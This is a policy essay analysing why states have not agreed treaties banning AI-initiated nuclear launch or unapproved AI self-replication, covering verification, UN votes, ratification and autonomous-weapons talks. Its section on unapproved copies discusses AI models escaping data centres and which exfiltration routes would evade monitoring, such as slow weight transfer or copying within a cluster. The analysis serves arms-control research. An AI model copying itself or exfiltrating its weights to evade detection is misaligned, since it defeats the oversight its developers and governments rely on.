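Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this mainly to fear for the regime. The United States was trying to get Saddam Hussein overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The same Iraqi office hid the weapons programmes and protected Saddam, so inspectors investigating the programmes would also learn about his security. In captured recordings, Saddam's officials discuss this danger. However, Iraq also planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, so it had more to protect than Saddam's safety.

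Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or aircraft. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty thought inspections to count ships "clearly unnecessary". Aircraft were harder to limit because civilian factories could switch to making bombers. France wanted inspections, but Britain feared they would reveal how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

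The best evidence that inspectors' access matters comes from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then decided that it could not accept them itself. Later in the decade it proposed access to a single production facility, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the others made there. The two sides then reached agreement. The new inspection plan was not the only reason, since Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in the meantime and wanted better relations. But negotiators had found a way to learn more about compliance while exposing fewer secrets.

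### Checking nuclear command

To verify even the narrow ban on AI starting a nuclear launch, inspectors would have to confirm that no software in a country's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems can send a valid launch order without a person. This task has almost every feature that Coe and Vaynman say makes inspection difficult. Software "leaves nothing to weigh or count", according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. A government could change the software an hour after the inspectors left, and permitted AI for early warning might run on the same computers.

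The inspectors would also learn too much. The code and network plans could show how orders travel, who takes over if the leaders die and which links would fail first. An enemy planning a surprise attack would want this information. It could also help hackers, since the Federation of American Scientists' *2026 on the precipice* (2026) warns that the American system's move from analogue to digital equipment is creating new vulnerabilities in cyberspace and elsewhere.

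Even researchers who study nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems know little about them. Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues, reporting on a workshop, count at least fifteen national NC3 systems and call most researchers' claims about them "necessarily modest" because of the secrecy.

Negotiators might follow the INF Treaty and have inspectors check only the last step of a launch. American missile crews launch by turning keys, and a government could let inspectors confirm that the equipment needs a human hand. This would reveal much less than showing them the code. But the inspectors could not rule out a second, hidden route for the launch order, which is the main worry about a system like Perimeter. They also could not tell whether the officer with the key was using any judgement or just obeying a machine.

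### Proposals for human control of nuclear weapons

Most proposals from 2025 and 2026 avoid the problem by leaving out inspections. Resolution 80/23 asks nuclear-armed states to publish their policies. A rival can learn the rule from a published policy, but not whether the armed forces follow it.

In September 2026, two experts who took part in a long-running US-China dialogue made more specific suggestions, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed red lines against AI deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems on its own. He also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argued that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's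 nuclear command.

To agree on a definition, each government would have to say something about the tasks it gives to machines, though it could stay general. Using the hotline might reveal more. A government that called to report that one of its AI systems had accidentally entered a Chinese or American network would be admitting that it had such a system and had lost control of it. It might still prefer that to being mistaken for an attacker. But the other government might not answer. Chinese officials did not take American calls during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

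Perry World House suggests that the commercial origins of AI could make an agreement easier. Companies' testing standards are already partly public, so an agreement could refer to them without exposing classified programmes. If a state promised to test its nuclear software to a public standard, its rivals would know what the tests were but would still have to take the results on trust.

A more ambitious approach is to build devices that confirm compliance automatically. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes such devices for AI data centres, possibly including military ones with no outside connection. The only information to leave the site would be a minimal statement of compliance that others could verify. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this would raise the chance of catching a cheat without making an attack more attractive. But the devices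 could not detect anything at a site that lacked them. The proposal also mainly concerns how developers train and test AI models, rather than how a launch order reaches a missile.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) doubts that such methods are ready for use against a hostile government. Better analysis also makes harmless-looking data more revealing, so the inspected state releases less. Its rival then becomes less certain and more inclined to demand access.

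Governments also have to decide how much uncertainty they can accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley notes that neither number came from a technical expert. Later that year the two countries signed a treaty that left out underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspection.

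### Checking for unapproved copies

A ban on self-replication would be hard to verify because most of the evidence is in private data centres, and a copy made with permission looks exactly like one made without it. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) counts a test only if the AI system completes the whole process without human help. The researchers know whether they helped, but an inspector would have to rely on the company's records of who approved what, which the company could alter.

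*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that checking every running instance of a model is hard. The most promising method is to keep the model's weights at a few monitored sites that are secure enough to stop the developer's own staff from removing them. This would make escape less likely and easier to detect, but it would not work for Qwen and other models whose weights are already public.

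Inspectors could also watch what leaves a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes work towards checking all the data that enters or leaves a group of AI computers. A leading model's weights are a very large file, so a sudden transfer might stand out. A model that sent its weights out slowly, or made a copy inside the same cluster, would be harder to catch.

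Inspections of known data centres are of little use once a copy has escaped. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using satellite images and suppliers' records to find hidden data centres, but warns that thousands of ordinary consumer devices working together could defeat methods that focus on AI chips. Daley considers training reasonable to monitor because training a leading model takes a large building full of chips, but an escaped copy of a small model might need only one well-equipped machine.

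Inspecting data centres to enforce a rule on AI training, as Daley imagines, would also expose secrets. Inspectors could learn where a country's computing bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work, and records of data traffic could reveal much of the same. I still think the trade-off between verification and secrecy is milder than in NC3, because a commercial data centre contains fewer of the secrets that protect a state from attack. Companies could reduce the problem further by building AI data centres away from military sites, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends.

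The two governments would also have more reason to cooperate, because neither wants a model to escape. A state might hide an escape out of embarrassment or to protect a company, but it would gain nothing from the escape itself. The copy might also turn up on a rival's computers, where the rival could find it without an inspection. Prompt reporting may therefore matter more than inspections. Governments would depend on companies for those reports. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) points out that leading AI companies can change global security faster than states can write rules.

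All this would make a self-replication treaty difficult to enforce, but it doesn't explain why no government has proposed one. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, treats willingness to negotiate as a question that comes before enforcement, and governments have not settled whether to negotiate on self-replication.

### Whether a cheap ban needs verification

If nobody wants to do what a ban forbids, there is little cheating to catch, so an unverified promise should be enough. Coe and Vaynman's own model supports this objection. They assume state B would arm without an agreement, and set aside the opposite case as "uninteresting" because no agreement would then be necessary. A low-cost prohibition is very close to that opposite case.

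Suppose the forbidden capability in the example would raise what B gets from 4 to 5, instead of to 7, and the other numbers stay the same. The temptation is then 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 − 0.1 = −0.01, so B would lose by cheating even if A had no chance of catching the attempt. No inspections are necessary, so it doesn't matter what inspectors would have seen.

One reply is that a mistake about a rival's intentions could be catastrophic. If China wrongly believed that humans controlled every American launch, a software fault could destroy Chinese cities. But the same fault could destroy them without a treaty, so signing adds to the danger only if China then takes fewer precautions.

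The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, expects China to cheat on AI treaties while domestic law holds the United States to its promises. This fear, like other fears of cheating, matters much less for a promise that the United States intends to keep anyway.

A better reply is that intentions can change. A government that rejects automatic launch in peacetime may want it in a crisis, when it fears that an attack could kill its leaders within minutes. In the model, both the value of the forbidden capability and the temptation to cheat would then rise. If automatic launch required only a software change, the government could adopt it quickly. AI Frontiers similarly argues that states could change or ignore existing restraints on AI in nuclear decisions.

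The risk that a rival will break an unverified ban in a crisis is a good reason to expect less from the ban, but not to refuse it. If the rival does break it, the other side is roughly where it would have been with no ban. In calmer times, the ban could still discourage armed forces from building the system, which would leave them less to switch on later.

Signing could, however, expose an honest state to accusations. If a rival claimed that the state had secretly automated its missiles, the state couldn't disprove this without opening its command system to inspectors, and its refusal would look like guilt, as Iraq's did. This seems to me the best argument that secrecy could defeat even a ban that requires states to give up little. But the United States and other governments have already publicly promised human control, and a rival could accuse them of breaking those promises too. The risk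 therefore exists without a treaty, though a treaty would make the accusation more serious.

The diplomatic record also gives the verification explanation little direct support. France, Russia and India objected to resolution 80/23 mainly because of its balance, definitions, timing or complexity. Pakistan came closest to complaining about secrecy when it said the text did not reflect differences in how much nuclear-armed states disclose. The United States and China endorsed human control in 2024 without either side asking to inspect anything. According to a speaker in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the United States had worked for a couple of years to get China to make such a statement, and the result was the same sentence in two accounts of a meeting, which the speaker would not call an agreement.

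### The Biological Weapons Convention

Critics of unverified bans usually cite the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty, in force since 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

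*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) reports that negotiators later tried to add verification, but major powers blocked their draft in 2001. Daley gives several reasons for the failure. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons, and inspectors might see valuable commercial processes unrelated to weapons. Governments also disagreed about export controls and research on defences against biological attack.

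The Soviet breach proves that an unverified ban can fail to stop a state that wants the weapon. But the American case fits the objection better. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, so the treaty required the United States to give up little more, and it joined without inspections. The Soviet programme was dangerous, but it would have been at least as dangerous if the United States had stayed out.

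A state with no plan to automate nuclear launch is in the position the United States was in when it signed the convention, while a state that secretly wants an automatic system is in the Soviet Union's position. The convention gives reason not to rely on the second state's promise, but it also shows that the first has little to lose by signing an unverified ban. Later governments may have learned only to distrust such promises, and so may insist on inspections where Nixon did not.

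States often sign arms control agreements that provide for no checks. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. They consider these agreements fragile because nothing in them slows a collapse once trust is gone. The figure includes only agreements that states reached, so we can't use it to estimate how many others failed over verification. Some agreements without inspectors may also have covered things that spies could easily see, such as battleships.

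States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. If governments insist on verification for AI, they are asking for something they have seldom agreed on since the 1990s.

### Why states wait to restrict a new technology

Secrecy can also prevent a ban long before anyone discusses inspections. Canfil argues in *Controlling Tomorrow* that the secrecy that stops rivals from copying the leading state's work also hides how close they are to catching up. By the time the leader discovers that a rival is close behind, the technology is usually emerging or already in use. The leader has then missed its chance to ban it in advance and may be stuck in a competition it can't win. Canfil's later article, *The Opacity Trap* (2026), also examines why states wait, and Perry World House cites it for the point that states want to stay flexible while a technology is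 new.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a new weapon is worth 10 to the leader if it keeps the lead and −4 if a rival catches up, while an early ban is worth 1. If *p* is the probability that the rival catches up, developing the weapon has an expected value of 10(1 − *p*) − 4*p*, or 10 − 14*p*. The leader should prefer the ban only if *p* is above about 0.64. A rival that hides its progress can keep the leader's estimate of *p* below that level until it is too late for an early ban.

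But this result holds only if a lead is worth a lot. If it were worth only 0.5, developing the weapon would be worth 0.5 − 4.5*p*, which is less than 1 whatever the rival is doing, so the leader should accept the ban at once. Canfil's account is therefore more convincing for limits on AI development than for bans on automatic launch or unapproved copying, unless governments are unsure what those capabilities are worth.

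Canfil addressed that kind of uncertainty in an earlier version of the theory, presented at Harvard's Belfer Center. When leaders know little about a technology, they depend on advisers whose organisations want either to speed up research or to slow it down. Leaders who are pessimistic about future security may choose an early ban as a hedge, because a rival that learns to use the technology in the meantime may no longer want to negotiate.

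Canfil tested this on four cases involving unusual Cold War technologies, using newly declassified records from seven archives. Advance bans were far more common than even supporters of arms control had suggested, and states could want them without trust or a way to verify compliance. If so, something else must explain why governments have not tried an unverified treaty on AI and nuclear launch, especially when so many of their leaders now say AI frightens them.

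## The case that status, forum and domestic politics are the obstacle

A government with no AI rival could turn down a treaty on AI and nuclear launch. It might refuse to take rules about its nuclear weapons from countries that have none, or refuse to let the UN deal with AI. It might expect its own legislature to reject the treaty. Or it might agree with the treaty's terms but think they weren't worth years of negotiation. These reasons have little to do with inspections, so they could explain why governments haven't tried even an unverified ban.

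### Rules written by states without nuclear weapons

Resolution 80/23, which demands human control of nuclear command systems, came from Mexico and other states that have no nuclear weapons. Latin American countries created the first nuclear-free zone in 1967, and *Latin America's Long Game* (Anduiza, 2026) presents their push to keep AI out of nuclear command as part of a campaign for total nuclear disarmament. A government that intends to keep its nuclear weapons may see the resolution as another attempt to take them away. Russia's wish to hold the discussion mainly among nuclear-armed states fits this view.

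If status is the obstacle, the nuclear-armed states should also oppose other resolutions that prescribe what they do with their arsenals. The table shows General Assembly votes from the same session, as recorded by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will in *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025).

| Subject of the resolution | For | Against | Abstained |
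|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command (80/23) | 118 | 9 | 44 |
| Convention against using nuclear weapons | 116 | 50 | 11 |
| Reducing nuclear danger | 117 | 50 | 11 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 119 | 45 | 12 |
| Humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons | 135 | 11 | 33 |
| Steps towards a world without nuclear weapons | 147 | 5 | 26 |
| Treaty banning production of fissile material for weapons | 166 | 2 | 9 |
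| Expert group on verifying nuclear disarmament | 170 | 2 | 2 |

Britain, France and the United States asked for votes on each of the first five, so they treated the AI text much as they treat other nuclear resolutions they dislike. But only nine states opposed the AI text, six of them nuclear-armed. Fifty opposed the convention against using nuclear weapons, and at least 41 of those had no nuclear weapons, since only nine states do. Many states that vote against the usual disarmament texts, probably including much of NATO, only abstained on the AI text. Opposition followed the possession of nuclear weapons more closely here than in the older disputes, as the status explanation would lead us to expect.

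The last two rows are harder to explain. A ban on producing fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that make nuclear bombs explode, would limit how many weapons a state could build, which is a bigger sacrifice than resolution 80/23 calls for. Yet only two states voted against the ban, so at least seven of the nine nuclear-armed states did not. They may have been less worried because governments would negotiate the treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, where all nine are members and any one of them can block a decision. Perhaps these states care more about controlling how rules on their arsenals are written than about avoiding such rules.

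Resolutions from nuclear-armed states don't necessarily get more support either. India has long sponsored the resolutions on a convention and on reducing nuclear danger, which drew the most opposition of those in the table. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, wrote the resolution on steps towards a world without them. According to the United Nations, China, Russia and North Korea voted against it, but the United States, Britain and France did not.

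The nuclear-armed states divided roughly along the lines of their rivalries on Japan's text, but the United States and Russia voted together on the AI text. Their common interest as nuclear powers explains this better than their rivalry does, although it does not explain why China, India and Pakistan only abstained.

Nuclear-armed states also stay away from meetings where others set the terms. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reports that all nine boycotted the December 2026 conference of ban-treaty members, which appealed for human control. Melissa Parke, president of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said the conference had still influenced them, citing a new British inquiry into nuclear test veterans and a French law that widened compensation for test victims. Neither step limits weapons, and Parke, as a campaigner, has reason to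 credit the conference with them.

The main weakness of the status explanation is that it covers only texts written by others. Concern for status would not stop the nuclear-armed states from writing a treaty themselves. The five that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises could agree on one in private, and doing so would even advertise their special position. Status therefore doesn't explain why they have so far made only voluntary promises.

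### American opposition to UN authority over AI

The US government objects to the UN having authority over AI, even on subjects where the UN would restrain nobody. This position is recent. In 2024 the United States voted for a General Assembly resolution that encouraged states to study the opportunities and risks of military AI. The First Committee approved the draft by 165 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

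In 2025 the Assembly voted 167 to 5 to adopt a similar text that included a plan for three days of informal discussion in Geneva. This time the United States voted no, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi.

In its explanation of vote, the American delegation told the committee that the Trump administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It warned of a "global governance regime" that would control American forces as well as the technology, and called any attempt to settle AI's future at the UN a "gross violation of national sovereignty". But it said it welcomed talks outside the UN with other countries on military AI.

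The United States then stayed away from the Geneva discussion in June 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that many participants stressed that humans must decide on any use of nuclear weapons. Washington had endorsed that principle several times, and the participants could not have imposed anything on it.

The UN's scientific panel on AI is a clearer test, because the panel has no power over anyone. Its 40 members, including two Americans and two Chinese, assess the effects and risks of AI. The General Assembly approved the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, while China, Russia and America's European and Asian allies voted in favour.

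Lauren Lovelace of the US mission called the panel "a significant overreach" and said AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", according to Newsday. An expert report can't slow down an American company, so fear of losing speed is a strange reason to vote against the panel, unless the government expects the report to lead to rules later.

Washington has also become more willing to stand alone at the UN on subjects far from AI, which makes its AI votes look less like a special case. From 2022 to 2025 the First Committee adopted a yearly resolution on the illegal trade in small arms without a vote. In October 2026 the resolution passed 178 to 1, with only the United States against, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対*, 2026). In November the United States voted against a text on trade and development, partly because it thought the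 discussion belonged in places such as the World Trade Organization.

Other governments can also care which forum is used. In late November 2026 a UN committee approved a draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. The draft left out military uses and would mainly confirm the UN's role in discussing AI and development. Russia wrote it, and Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. A Russian diplomat said it appealed to countries that wanted a digital future free of dictates from certain states and corporations, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026).

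European governments had supported the scientific panel nine months earlier, but they opposed Russia's draft. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the European Union objected because the draft would influence a separate UN process before the real discussions there had begun. It also reports that Canada, speaking for Australia and New Zealand as well, called its objections mainly procedural. In all, 57 states voted against a text that would have prohibited nothing. Mistrust of Russia may well have played a part, but few of these states were worried about losing an AI race to Russia.

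Hostility to the UN doesn't explain everything the United States has turned down. The United States signed neither the outcome of the 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña nor the Paris Declaration on AI safety, though both were outside the UN. It says it welcomes talks elsewhere, but these have produced a dialogue with China and an incident channel, not a binding ban. There was also no treaty on AI and nuclear launch in 2024, when Washington was supporting UN texts on AI. At most, hostility to the UN explains why the UN route has been closed since 2025.

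### Whether the change of vote expresses the race

Klare links the 2025 votes to President Trump's talk of an AI race and to the tech industry's claim that even mild international controls threaten its work. On this reading, opposition to the UN is one form the race takes.

Some of the American statements support him. Lovelace said that the United States, as the world leader in AI, would do all it could to speed up innovation and would not hand authority over AI to bodies that "authoritarian regimes" might influence. In 2025 the American delegation also complained that UN involvement would "stifle innovation". These are the arguments of a government that thinks it is ahead and doesn't want others to slow it down.

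But rivalry alone can't explain the change, since it was just as strong in 2024, when Washington voted in favour. That year the United States also led the first General Assembly resolution on AI. It then supported a second, sponsored by China, on giving poorer countries fair access to the technology, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*.

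Klare could answer that a government's vote depends on how it thinks it can win the race. The Biden administration may have believed that the United States would do better if it helped to write the rules, while the Trump administration believes that it will do better without them. The rivalry could then be the same in both years and still partly explain the 2025 vote.

This is possible, but the change in the vote would come from the new administration and its view of international rules. The small-arms vote suggests that this view extends well beyond AI, so the administration might well have voted the same way without a rival. China's support for the scientific panel fits either account, since a country that is behind may support international bodies that could restrain the leader.

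### Ratification and American law

Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 can block it if all 100 vote. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, three years after the United States signed it, and has not approved it since.

Senators who might vote no can also ask for something in return for their support. In 2010, while the Obama administration was seeking votes for New START, it promised to spend more on the factories and laboratories that maintain American nuclear weapons. A president may consider that a fair price for limits on Russian missiles, but it's a lot to pay for a ban on something the United States has already said it won't do, so a president might never submit or even negotiate such a treaty.

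The record in Congress suggests that senators wouldn't object to the idea itself. In 2023 a Democratic senator and three House members, two Democrats and a Republican, sought a law against letting AI launch nuclear weapons. Congress later adopted a softer statement of principle. The defence act for 2026 dealt with other parts of the problem. It required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI and a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses, according to LawAI, a legal research institute.

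The ban returned in June 2026, when the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the next defence act. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the draft would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Most of the language came from two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the main text. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting as well. Like the nuclear-armed governments at the UN, the senators accepted a narrow ban more readily than a wider one.

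Committee approval doesn't make the ban law. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's had cleared only the committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The House committee's text was less specific and left more to the Pentagon, and Liang calls the Senate provisions' prospects uncertain.

The Trump administration has been loosening its own rules on military AI. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, and in June Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons. Neither order concerned nuclear launch, but officials who are loosening these rules may not want a treaty that would make one of their rules permanent.

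The treaty could fail even if the narrow ban became law. If 62 senators supported the ban, they would have the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster and pass it as a law, but would be five short of the 67 needed for a treaty. Some of the 62 might also oppose making the same commitment to China and Russia, because Congress can repeal an American law whenever it likes.

A president can avoid the two-thirds rule by making an executive agreement, which can bind the United States under international law without going to the Senate as a treaty. Congress can also approve an agreement by simple majorities in both houses, as it did in 1972 with the first limits on American and Soviet missile launchers. Senators would probably object to using either route for a nuclear subject, but a narrow ban that follows existing US policy would be one of the easier cases.

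Ratification also can't explain why the United States voted against Resolution 80/23 at the UN, because the resolution was not binding and the Senate had no role in it. The two-thirds rule applies only to the United States, so it gives Britain, France, Russia and China no reason to avoid a treaty among themselves, unless they don't want one without the United States. The rule is best thought of as an extra obstacle late in the process, at a stage no government has reached.

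### A ban that wins a leader little

A state benefits from a ban when the ban changes what others do. If no government plans to let AI launch its nuclear weapons, banning this changes nobody's plans, and a leader who negotiates the ban has few results to show.

Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* reports how Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, explained the 2024 statement with China. Sullivan said nobody had thought either country was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. He said the two governments had agreed because both were leaders in the technology, and human control of nuclear decisions was a "straightforward proposition" and "a good place to start". He also valued the statement as evidence that the two countries could manage risks together while they competed.

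The leaders probably issued the statement despite the same weak demand because it took so little work. They were meeting anyway, and each government needed only to add a sentence to its account of the meeting. Governments didn't have to define human control, design inspections or go to a legislature.

An example with made-up numbers shows how the same low demand could allow a statement but prevent a treaty. Suppose each leader values a public promise at 3, mostly for the goodwill, and thinks making it binding would add 2 by committing later governments. On the same scale, the time and effort required are 1 for the statement and 10 for the treaty.

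- The statement is worth 3 − 1 = 2, so the leaders issue it.
- A treaty on top of the statement is worth 2 − 10 = −8, so they stop there.

This example does not depend on rivalry, and neither country loses anything by keeping the ban. The statement makes the treaty less attractive because the leaders already have the goodwill. Without the statement, the treaty would have been worth 3 + 2 − 10 = −5, which is still too little but better than with it. A treaty limiting missiles could easily be worth 50 to each side, and subtracting 10 from that would not matter much.

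The numbers for the nuclear ban may be too low, however. Suppose a treaty reduced the chance of a war that would kill 100 million people by one in 100,000. On average it would save 1,000 lives, which would justify a great deal of diplomacy. Demand for such a valuable treaty can still be weak, because leaders may not notice the benefit or get credit for it, and voters rarely thank a leader for a war that didn't happen.

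Leaders may pay more attention after a disaster. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, an essay written while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, points out that governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency while people were still feeling the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. There had been no comparable shock from AI. It also notes that no major jurisdiction had banned the development of general AI, either because the threat didn't seem immediate or because a ban might push the research elsewhere. The second reason is a version of the race explanation, but it hardly applies to automatic launch or unapproved copying, because few countries would want to attract either.

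The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 were something of a shock, and governments responded by asking for testing and incident reports. But no AI system had started a nuclear launch, and no escaped copy had caused a comparable public crisis. Weak demand seems to explain the lack of a self-replication ban better than status or ratification does, since no government has asked for one.

A 1971 treaty gives us reason to doubt that weak demand alone explains the lack of agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep nuclear weapons off the seabed, where neither had put any. They wrote the basic draft together, and the US Senate approved the treaty. Governments sometimes negotiate a ban on something nobody is doing, perhaps because an easy agreement helps them reach harder ones. The United States and China could have treated the nuclear ban the same way after 2024, particularly since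 Sullivan had described it as a place to start.

Demand also varied between states. American officials had worked for about two years to get the 2024 sentence from China, which suggests they wanted it, and 118 states voted for resolution 80/23. According to the Just Security essay, the countries most interested in AI regulation have the least leverage. This applies to a nuclear ban too, since the states that most want one have no launch systems for it to cover.

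Indifference is also a poor explanation for a vote against a resolution. A government that sees no value in a resolution can abstain, as China did, or support it and then ignore it. The United States, Britain, France and Russia asked for votes on resolution 80/23 and then opposed it, so they evidently cared about something in the text or about who would write the next resolution.

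## Where the explanations predict different things

Every explanation for the missing bans can account for the absence of a treaty, so we can choose between them only where their predictions differ. The table lists four questions on which they do.

| Explanation | Do cheap bans get further than costly ones? | What do states' positions follow? | Did rivals agree to cheap bans in the past? | Do states outside the AI race act differently? |
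|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost version | Yes, all the way to treaties | What the text would cost each state | Yes, even when relations were bad | Yes, they accept costly bans too |
| Distrust version | Only as voluntary promises | Who proposed the text and who else must sign | Mostly when relations were good | Yes, they make treaties with states they trust |
| Secrecy and verification | Only if they need few checks | How much inspectors would see | Yes, if nobody insisted on inspections | A little, since they have fewer secrets to protect |
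| Status and forum | No, authorship matters more | Possession of nuclear weapons, and the body in charge | Yes, if the great powers wrote them | Yes, states without nuclear weapons back limits on them |
| Domestic politics | Not reliably | Changes of government | Yes, but with slow ratification | No clear pattern |
| Weak demand | No, the bans people want get further | How urgent the subject seems | Mostly after a scare | No, they don't ask for them either |

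These are simplified predictions, and several explanations could be true at once.

### Autonomous weapons and nuclear launch

The closest comparison for the nuclear ban is the attempt to regulate autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Armed forces have good reason to want them, because a drone that finds its own target can keep working after the enemy jams its radio link, and one soldier can send out many of them. The cost version therefore predicts that a ban on these weapons will make less progress than a ban on automatic nuclear launch.

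The votes at the UN General Assembly seem to support the opposite conclusion. On 1 December 2025 the Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). Of the states that took part, 93% supported it, compared with 69% for resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command, which was voted on the same day.

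But the two resolutions call for different things. Resolution 80/23 demands human control of entire nuclear command systems. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), the other calls on diplomats to finish drafting the elements of a possible agreement, with a view to future negotiations. A government can vote for more drafting without giving up any drones. The United States voted for the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. A year later Human Rights Watch (2024), which campaigns for a treaty, named it, India, Israel and Russia as states that had exploited the consensus rule in the talks themselves.

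Support in committee has stayed about the same since then, with 161 votes in 2024, 156 in 2025 and 163 in 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the 2026 figure. The talks in Geneva are a better test because their members could write binding rules there.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 members and a separate protocol for each type of weapon it restricts. Members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 and decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In 2023 they told a group of experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". In 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries that the group's draft was good enough to start negotiating from, and by September 2026 more than 70 agreed, according to Automated Decision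 Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That month nearly 130 countries accepted a text defining autonomous weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

In November the CCW held a review conference, which could have started those talks. The Associated Press reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting them there. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

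Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the wording through the final days. He works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, so his judgements are partisan, but his sequence of drafts is useful. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, it still included a commitment to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". An hour and a half later, the delegates had deleted the reference to prohibitions and restrictions and changed "negotiate" to "elaborate".

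The members finally agreed to draw up an instrument by consensus by 2028, but left open whether it would be binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel had opposed them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Advocacy groups mainly blame Russia, which, like the United States, wants fewer limits on developing these weapons. These accounts do not name China among the main opponents. It may have had less to fear from a ban, because its own narrow definition of these weapons would exclude most of those an army might want.

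Which of the two bans has got further depends on how we measure progress. If we look at what the leading military powers have promised, the nuclear ban is ahead, as the cost version predicts. The United States, Britain, France and China have all endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, whereas in Geneva the United States and Russia would not accept a mandate that even mentioned prohibitions on autonomous weapons.

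A treaty on autonomous weapons is closer than one on AI and nuclear launch. The first has a group of experts, a draft, a deadline and about 100 governments that want binding rules, while nobody has begun to draft the second. Weak demand for a nuclear launch treaty explains this better than how much states would have to give up, since people can already see drones at work in Ukraine and Sudan, but no AI system has launched a nuclear weapon.

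The cost version therefore gains some support from the promises and none from the treaties. The distrust version does slightly better, because it predicts that rivals will endorse a low-cost ban and then decline to be bound by it. But any theory that says the great powers dislike binding rules about weapons predicts the same thing. The comparison would be more revealing if someone had offered these states a binding text on launch alone.

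### Rivals, governments and forums

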